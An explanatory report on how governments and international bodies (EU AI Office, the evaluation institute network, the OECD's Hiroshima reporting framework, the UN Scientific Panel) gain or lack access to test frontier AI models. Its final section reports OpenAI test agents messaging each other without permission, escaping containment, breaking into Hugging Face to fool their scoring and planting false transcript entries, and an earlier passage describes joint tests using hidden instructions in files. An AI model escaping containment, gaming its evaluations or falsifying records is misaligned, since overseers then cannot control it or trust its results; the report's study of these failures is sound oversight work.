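The Commission spent much of 2026 trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In April, Germany's cybersecurity agency was talking to Anthropic but could not test the first Mythos model, The Decoder reported. By May, the Commission had been asking for access for weeks without success, while OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the AI Office, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Regnier responded that once the Office had its powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to the privacy association IAPP.

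At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Members of that programme may use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine. The EU was not ready to receive the model straight away because it still had to build a framework for secure access, a source told Agence Europe for *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Then the American export controls of June intervened, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

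On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got Astra about a week after its release and Mythos 5 three months after its release. The Next Web noted in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA had. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether its safeguards were on. *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had by then launched Mythos 5.1, which the EU did not have.

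ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was not early access, and the law probably did not produce it. The Commission has not said whether the powers it gained in August influenced Anthropic. They may have helped, since ENISA received the model less than six weeks after they took effect. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before they took effect, and the export controls and the EU's own security arrangements explain much of the delay. OpenAI had shared its cyber model in May, when the Office could not yet compel any company to do so. Joining Glasswing also served a different purpose from an evaluation under the Act, because defenders use Mythos to find holes in their own systems, while evaluators need to learn how much the model would help an attacker.

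### Limits of market and staff

The Act applies to companies that supply models on the EU market, so a developer could avoid an evaluation by keeping a model out of Europe. Free supply for commercial use counts as well as sale, so giving Mythos to a few European firms would probably bring it under the Act. The Act is harder to apply to a model that only Americans can use or one that the developer is still testing. Legal experts already disagree about whether it applies to the summer's hacking incidents, Bot Mutiny reports. When journalists asked in September which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to answer, according to Cornelißen. A model that is not on sale to Europeans can still harm them, because an attacker in another country can use it against a European hospital.

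EU law gives the Office strong powers over a reluctant developer, but they would be of little use if the developer's own government blocked access. If the US government barred a company from exporting a model and the Commission demanded access to it, the company would have to disobey one of them. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and the company would surely argue that it had no choice. The EU could still ban the model from its market, but that would have little effect on a company already forbidden to sell there.

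The Office also needs people to run the tests. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit with the evaluation powers had 36 staff in late July. In June, Virkkunen had put the figure at more than 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff, in a parliamentary reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Either number is well under half of AISI's technical staff, and the unit has to supervise companies as well as test models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

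Recruitment has been difficult. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, in 2025 the safety unit had no head and the Office had no lead scientific adviser, although the unit had attracted some good researchers, including one from AISI. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its adviser, and his job includes supporting model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

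Contractors could fill some of the gap, since Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must be independent of AI developers, and panel members cannot have any job or contract with a developer that could affect their impartiality. The rule is sensible, but many people who can test frontier models learned how by working for the developers, as employees or contractors. The Office may have to choose between ineligible experts and those who still need to learn the work, and an eight-week evaluation leaves little time for that.

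## The institute network, the G7 and the OECD

Unlike the EU's AI Office, most governments outside the EU cannot demand evidence from companies, so they rely on what companies and friendly governments choose to tell them. Governments can compare testing methods, collect companies' reports about themselves, or share confidential test results with each other. The institute network mostly compares methods, while the G7 and the OECD collect self-reports. Neither activity would show a foreign ministry that a particular unreleased model is dangerous, because that would require someone to share a confidential result.

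### Ten members and a new name

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most are rich countries on good terms with Washington, and China is not a member. Canada's industry ministry published the founding mission statement as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. In it, members planned to run joint tests and share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which left each member free to decide what to share.

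The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, where they removed "safety" from the network's name and Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. CAISI, the American member, hosted the talks. Two months later, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

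### Three joint tests

In the first joint test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama-3.1 405B on public sets of questions. On school mathematics problems, Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9% and the American team at 96.4%. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the three teams then shared their code and the model's answers to find out why their scores differed. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

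British and American teams scored the same model differently on a reading test because they chose different instructions, not because either made a mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions and scored it at 73.3%, while the American team spent longer improving its instructions and got 82.7%. A ministry that received only one of these figures could not tell how much of it was due to the model and how much to the testers. Governments therefore have to compare methods before they can make much use of each other's results, whether or not those results are secret.

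The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. Singapore ran the tests in ten languages, and other institutes helped judge the replies. In Kiswahili, Kenya's evaluators found cases where a model added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. A team without Kiswahili speakers could easily have missed this.

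The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, and every member except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools that could do no real damage. Some tasks were open requests for help with a crime. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money.

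The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These rates partly reflect incompetence, because the scoring counted some harmless tasks as failures when the agent could not work the tools. The institutes also ran each combination of model and language only once, so a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. They used other AI models as graders, which disagreed with human judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

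Britain led the strand on hacking. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 challenges from two public benchmarks. They varied the tools, the instructions and the limit on how much text each model could process. One model reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark, but doubling the limit made almost no difference. A year later AISI warned that low limits could hide a model's hacking ability. Newer models probably make better use of a high limit. If so, advice based on the 2025 models could have led an evaluator in 2026 to stop a test too early.

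The published report identifies the models only by letter, so a government could not use it to decide whether to restrict a particular product. Seah and colleagues state that results were not the main purpose. The exercise improved the members' testing without requiring any of them to reveal a damaging fact about a named company.

It also gave members very different kinds of experience. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Canada is much richer than Kenya and had a similar role, so money does not fully explain the division of work. The researchers could not tell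 whether either country had chosen its role. A member that writes good tasks gains useful experience, but may still be unable to repeat the test on its own when a new model appears.

Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network, but Singapore and South Korea ran a joint follow-up, which they published as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They gave agents 12 routine jobs, such as helping to onboard a new employee, to see whether the agents would leak information when nobody was attacking them.

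### The guidance from Seoul

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document around its meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a manual for outside evaluators, including new ones. Some of its advice addresses problems from the first joint test. It advises evaluators to record every setting and keep full logs. It also advises them to tune their instructions on one set of questions and report results from another, because instructions tuned to the final questions can inflate the score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the reported result.

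The manual covers automated tests that already exist. It leaves out agents, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person complete a task, how to build a new test, and how to interpret results. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities need most of these. To judge whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, for example, they have to decide what a score means for a real attempt, and they would often want to watch people try parts of the work with and without the model.

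The narrow scope has advantages. Ten institutes can agree more quickly on how to run a multiple-choice test than on how to test whether a model helps with weapons, and a public manual for weapons tests could help people who want to misuse a model. Simple tests also give new institutes a place to start. The AI Security Institute expects the next guidance to pay particular attention to agents, which would bring it closer to the cases that worry governments most.

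### Whether members share secret results

The public record shows members exchanging code, logs, test questions and advice, but not all ten exchanging confidential results about named models. They may do so privately, with little public trace, but their statements suggest that they have not settled the rules. After the San Diego meeting, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what evaluators should share as "an open question".

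In July, Canada's institute named the network's members among the trusted parties that "could" receive sensitive details under the proposal in ISED's post. To exchange such details routinely, members would need a confidentiality regime that AI companies also trusted, and the manual from Seoul does not contain one.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) explains why these two institutes, which have privileged access to models, might withhold information from other network members. Thurnherr recommends that they share testing standards, software and incident definitions by default, and decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods and results for models already on sale. Testing methods need this caution because an attacker could use the same techniques to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Thurnherr advises against normally giving the whole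 network pre-release results or access to the model itself, though the institutes might share these with a close ally. A company whose secrets reached a foreign competitor could stop cooperating, and an institute that cannot compel access would then lose its evidence.

This was a proposal, but it fits what the institutes have published. Confidential results are more likely to pass between pairs of members than among all ten. The Logic reported that Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to share information and develop tests together, and AISI says it shares findings with international counterparts.

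The September dispute showed that membership in the network does little to protect a country's access to models. AISI lost early access to American models for several weeks, even though Britain was coordinating the network and the United States was a member. If the coordinator could lose access, Kenya or Canada could hardly rely on the network to supply early results.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs the accompanying reporting framework, which opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies and other organisations describe in their own words how they find and manage risks, govern themselves, inform the public and help people recognise AI-generated content. They also describe their safety research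 and their work for wider human interests.

The OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations, in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By late 2025 the number had reached 24, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research observatory. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did companies better known for telecommunications or business software, such as NTT and Salesforce (EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*). The annex to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, gives the length of each report. Amazon covered all the topics in 23 pages and the Japanese company ABEJA in ten.

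The OECD does not check whether the answers companies submit to its reporting framework are true. Its staff confirm that a company has answered every question and that the links work, as the law blog Inside Global Tech explained in *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025). The OECD makes each organisation responsible for the accuracy of its own report and warns readers that being listed does not certify compliance with the code. It also told companies not to include confidential or proprietary data. This exclusion makes the framework easy to run, because the OECD publishes the reports in full and needs no secure room for them, but it also removes most of the information that would help a government judge a new model.

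The reports rarely include the detail a government would want. A company can truthfully report that it tests its models for hacking skills before release without saying what the latest model scored, whether the safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried or what result would have stopped the launch. Observatorio Global UDLAP describes the reports as general accounts with few numbers, in which some companies answered "not applicable". Because the reports cover an organisation's practices as a whole, they may show that a company has a good procedure but not whether it followed that procedure for a particular model.

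The review by Bogen and colleagues, published by Brookings, found that the flexible format had encouraged a wide range of organisations to take part but made their reports hard to compare. It also found that companies benefited internally from preparing a report, and it recommended stronger verification. The reports have some value for outsiders too, since a journalist or regulator can hold a company to a practice it has described in public.

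The OECD released a shorter version of the framework in 2026, partly to attract small and medium-sized firms (OECD 2026). Its next review would include organisations that reported by 1 September, and the OECD invites them to update their reports once a year. At the pace of recent releases, an annual report could be several models out of date. More reports from small firms will show how AI practice is developing across the economy, but a ministry worried about frontier models would gain more from detailed, checked reports by the few companies that build them.

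### Evian and the Paris Declaration

The G7 also took up AI at Evian in 2026, under France's presidency. The Paris Declaration of 9 November lists the Evian meeting among several efforts that prepared the way for cooperation, but attributes no specific decision to it. Nothing in the declaration suggests that the G7 gained its own testers, access to models or rules for handling secrets at Evian. The year's clearest change to the evidence the G7 receives was the shorter Hiroshima framework, which the OECD launched on 2 June.

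Governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration together. By 10 November the signatories included Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan's Sakana AI and four civil-society signatories, and notes that others could still join.

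The Dutch government's list of signatories did not include the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI. Germany and Italy were also missing, which left Canada, France, Japan and Britain as the only G7 countries on it. Those four were also the only members of the institute network to sign. The declaration gives the network a role in making methods and results easier to compare, so most of its members would be carrying out a plan they had not signed.

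The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository. A common format would let a government that cannot test models compare two reports and see whether the evaluators had asked the same question and given the model the same tools. But the declaration does not define "non-sensitive" or name anyone to decide which findings qualify. A developer worried about its reputation could call almost any bad result sensitive, and an evaluator who depends on that developer for access might not object.

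Some of the material proposed for the repository is risky to publish. The declaration mentions protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Canada signed the declaration, although its own institute had advised evaluators in July not to publish details that would help someone misuse a model. The signatories could publish a general outline and keep the working attacks private, but they would then need a separate, secure channel to share those attacks with the governments that have to defend against them.

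The signatories commit to very little on incidents. They recognise the value of better reporting between companies and governments, and of exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". They could build on the work of the OECD, which monitors public reports of incidents and proposed 29 criteria for describing them in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). Shared criteria help once somebody has decided to report, but a company whose agent escaped from a test could not learn from the declaration whom to call, how soon, or who would keep the details secret.

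Developers made a firmer promise to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, than to support outside testing. They will support independent evaluators where this is appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which gives AISI no new access. Unlike the Canadian version of the text, the Dutch government's version includes "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but it does not say who would verify what.

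Anthropic and OpenAI signed the declaration, but the US government did not. If the White House again asked them to withhold a model from a foreign institute, the declaration would give them no legal ground to refuse.

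## The UN Scientific Panel on AI

Most governments do not belong to the institute network, the G7 or the OECD. In 2025 the United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to provide evidence to all 193 of its members. The panel's 40 experts review published research. They have no laboratory and no right to companies' data, so their knowledge of frontier models depends on what developers, safety institutes and other researchers publish. The panel described much of this problem in its first report, in July 2026.

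### Forty experts with a narrow task

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025; resolution 79/325), members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They must produce one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe the evidence bearing on a policy but cannot tell governments which to choose. They can also write a thematic brief when they think one is necessary, as they did in September 2026.

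More than 2,600 people applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, including two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The co-chairs, whom the members elected in March, are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

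The panel may not study military AI. The June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) applied this limit only to the resolution itself. By July, negotiators had extended it to the panel's activities, and the General Assembly kept that wording, so the experts cannot take up a military question on their own initiative.

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which the panel presents its report. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with thousands of participants and about 1,600 written contributions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* session. Companies, academics and campaigners take part alongside governments, and the General Assembly asked for open and transparent discussion. This openness suits a public report, but nobody could safely present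 a confidential test result at the Dialogue. The Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules, and its co-chairs publish only a summary of what participants said.

### No right to data and no rules for secrets

The General Assembly told the UN panel to assess "existing research" and gave it no power to request data from developers or governments. The panel also has no body like the European Commission, which the EU's scientific panel can ask to obtain documents from a company. A member of the UN panel could still ask a company for its test results, and the resolution lets the panel consult outside experts informally. The company could refuse, and would have a good reason to, because the panel has no published arrangements for keeping such material confidential.

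As UN "experts on mission", panel members promise not to take instructions from any government, and general UN rules govern their conduct. But the resolution has no rules for keeping company secrets confidential. According to Tony Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and left the panel to write its own procedures. The panel could therefore adopt confidentiality rules, but those rules could not force a company to hand anything over.

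Bengio told the General Assembly in June that all members could attend every working group's meetings and read every group's drafts, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). This openness probably helped 40 people who had never worked together to finish a report quickly, but it would be a bad way to handle a method that works for bypassing a model's safeguards. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Those companies' competitors would be unlikely to want these members to read confidential test reports. At the June meeting, the EU's representative asked how the panel kept organisations affiliated with its members out of its internal deliberations.

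The resolution does not mention tests either. A member could test a model at a university and publish the result, which the panel could then cite as existing research. But the member could test only models they could already use, which would rarely include unreleased ones. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a review planned for 2027. Until then, another body would have to test frontier models for the UN.

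### Money, staff and the dispute over independence

The General Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Members are unpaid, and *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*, from the American think tank AEI, warns that this may make it harder for experts from poorer countries to take part. A retreat in Madrid had helped the panel meet its deadline, and at the June briefing Bengio asked governments to fund more meetings in person. Since the panel has to ask for help to fund meetings, it could not pay for the kind of testing that AISI does.

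Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries while governments were designing the panel. The governments argued most about how independent the panel should be from them. The developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Iran said the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", according to Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue*. Developing countries had reason to worry that a panel they could not influence would neglect their questions. But governments could also use such influence to soften findings about their own companies, and the countries where those companies are based have the most at stake.

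Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies and of the UN's own agencies, which compete with one another for money and responsibilities. According to Oweke, governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the secretariat and wanted to draw on staff from across the UN. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with help from other agencies. The panel describes the secretariat's role as support, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the July report and answered to the panel on its content.

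The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the panel had not published the size and conditions of each donation, or its members' declarations of interests. It recommended pooled funding and a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must step aside. Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. In September the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026).

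Such ties do not show that a donor changed a finding, and Tucker and colleagues said they had no evidence of capture. But the panel has to judge how far to believe OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their own models. Readers who cannot inspect the underlying tests have to trust that judgement, so the panel would do well to publish the declarations and the amounts.

### What the July report found about access

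Companies largely design the methods for checking the safety of their own models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine to a common standard. AISI and the European AI Office are better placed than the panel's account suggests, although AISI still needs developers' permission.

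The panel also found that most countries, including many with advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35 and institutions elsewhere produced 13. Testing a model takes much less computing power than building one, so a medium-sized country could probably get enough to run tests. It would still need access to the model, usually from an American or Chinese company, and the panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models.

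The panel itself had to rely on developers' evidence. Its account of Anthropic's Mythos describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also describes a jump in security fixes to the Firefox browser, from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Its sources include Anthropic's announcement and an article by engineers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla's evidence is more useful because its engineers had to confirm the flaws before fixing them. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel warned about developers assessing themselves and then used developers' evidence without explaining how it had corrected for this. The panel had few alternatives, but it could have marked the figures that nobody outside the company had checked.

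The panel also had difficulty keeping up with AI. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa said at the launch on 1 July that the members had written the report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran only to May. That is much faster than the UN's climate panel, whose assessment cycles take six to seven years, but AI models change faster still. The report gives 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts designed to be very hard for AI. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

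A reporter asked at the launch why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would politicise its work. Ressa added that leaving policy to governments made the report usable in both Washington and Beijing. Their argument had merit, since American and Chinese members might never have agreed on who should inspect whose models. The panel came close to a recommendation elsewhere, when it called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists.

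### The evidence gaps and the military limit

The report ends with seven examples of subjects about which the panel could not draw confident conclusions. They include jobs, economic growth, the environment and whether governance measures work. Only one concerns a dangerous capability, the risk that people outside governments will use AI to make chemical or biological weapons. The panel found that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons but could not tell how large the resulting danger was.

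This list omits the lack of access to frontier models, although the panel had described it earlier in the report. At the launch, Ressa said that the gaps were mostly about access and standards, and named access for independent measurement as the first thing that would help. Different gaps need different remedies. Economists can learn more about jobs by collecting more data, but further published research will not reveal a test result that a company keeps private. On biological weapons, some of the best evidence is likely to be in classified files and in test reports that evaluators cannot safely publish. The panel could wait years for the literature to settle the question while a few governments already knew much more.

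The panel decided that it could not consider chemical and biological misuse "to the extent that they concern military domain". It can study whether a model would help a terrorist group, but not whether it would help a state's weapons programme. These questions are hard to separate, because the model's knowledge is the same in both cases and one test might be informative about both. A foreign ministry warned about one risk would want to know about the other. Cyberattacks raise a similar problem, since criminals and military hackers can exploit the same flaw in a hospital's software.

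In June the EU asked for briefs on cybersecurity and on malicious use by non-state groups, among other subjects. The July report listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments as examples of subjects for planned briefs, and areas such as space, courts and financial markets as possible ones. The panel left the list open, so it can still cover dangerous capabilities.

### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

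Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit in Britain. Like the UN panel, the report reviews published research and makes no policy recommendations. The panel cited the 2026 edition for several of its main points, including the finding that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. A ministry that reads this warning in both reports is therefore not seeing two independent findings.

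The two differ most in how they deal with disagreement. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition, which let the chair choose the writers and decide the final wording. Countries that had attended the summit nominated advisers, who commented on drafts and could have their remaining objections noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UN panel's 40 members had to reach broad consensus. They stated that no member was expected to endorse every point, but did not record who disagreed about what. Tucker and colleagues criticised this omission because governments learn from seeing where experts disagree.

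Ressa told the General Assembly that the need for consensus had pushed the panel towards the centre, and that governments were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A warning in the UN report is therefore strong evidence of concern, because it had to win consensus. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence of safety, since the members may have discussed the danger and failed to agree. A chair who can publish a disputed warning alongside the objections is better able to address a new risk when the evidence is still limited.

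The UN panel has more legitimacy than the International AI Safety Report. Every UN member had a vote on the panel's appointment, whereas about 30 countries nominated advisers for the first safety report. The panel also covers health, farming, schools, languages and jobs, which many governments care about more than frontier models. Its report covers all this in fewer than 50 pages, excluding references, so it gives dangerous capabilities less space than the safety report did.

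Neither group's rules give its authors access to secret evidence. The British rules allowed governments to keep parts of the process closed on grounds of government confidentiality and security classification, but did not entitle the authors to see classified tests.

### What a review of published research can detect

A small country without a safety institute gains a good deal from the panel. Its officials could not read hundreds of AI papers, judge which were sound and notice where the companies' claims conflicted. Scientists from rival countries have done much of that work for them, and a minister can cite the result without appearing to side with the United States or China. The panel can also bring together evidence that an American or British evaluator might overlook, such as its finding that models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data.

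The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also detect trends. If several published tests show that models are getting better at hacking, the panel can warn governments before most of them would have noticed. The panel calls itself an "early-warning system", which is a fair description for trends like this but less so for individual models. On 7 April, Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. The panel published its account twelve weeks later, well after AISI had tested the model.

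The panel would have no way to discover a dangerous capability in a model that a company had not released or described. It also could not tell whether a company had published its most worrying results or only the reassuring ones. More experts or more papers would not solve this, because a careful summary of selectively published tests has the same bias as the tests. For example, the panel can cite METR's October criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, but it cannot ask to see the unpublished evidence behind it to judge whether METR was right.

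## The Hugging Face breach and the speed of international bodies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, and the OECD's incident monitor listed it the same day. The evaluator METR published an investigation 36 days after the disclosure, and the UN panel published its first thematic brief 62 days after the disclosure. Between the disclosure and the day after the brief, OpenAI and Anthropic launched at least five new models.

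### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents, although OpenAI had given it no means of contacting them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant it was, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed its tests.

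By 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI received a security alert about its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed multiple chances to spot the activity. A faster international body would not have helped at this stage, because OpenAI needed almost ten weeks from the first message to understand what was happening.

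An institute with access to OpenAI's models was only slightly better placed. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that AISI had found models such as GPT-5.6 Sol increasingly able to carry out long, complex attacks. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents' activity. An internal research model did most of the damage, and even a guarantee of pre-release access would not have covered it, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

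### The OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor gathers news articles about AI incidents, and an AI system summarises and classifies each event. The monitor's entry of 21 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, correctly reported that OpenAI's models had escaped containment during a test and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view.

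A second entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, followed on 28 July. It identified the AI system as ChatGPT, although OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It also described breaches of four other platforms. In an update the same day, OpenAI said the agents had got into four accounts on four services, and that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face breach. A third entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, followed on 23 August. It grouped the breach with incidents at Meta and Anthropic and reported that Alabama had opened an investigation.

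A ministry that counted the monitor's entries would find three for one break-in. The monitor is still useful as an alert, particularly for a government with nobody assigned to follow AI news. But it contains no evidence beyond the press coverage, so its speed depends on how quickly companies disclose incidents and journalists report them.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR got much closer to the evidence. It reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

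OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 of the transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a draft report, they pointed out gaps in this selection, and OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

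METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in its July disclosure that the models were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. This matters to governments because every forum's evidence depends on tests that the model has not tampered with. Agents had planted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The false entries METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out others that were better hidden.

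The investigators had far too much text to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI also had a large say in what METR could examine and publish. Their agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. It also acknowledged considering, while drafting, whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A body with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about this.

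### The UN panel's brief

In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on public disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel lists no private records among its sources, so its independent evidence about the breach came largely from METR and was subject to the limits that METR had accepted.

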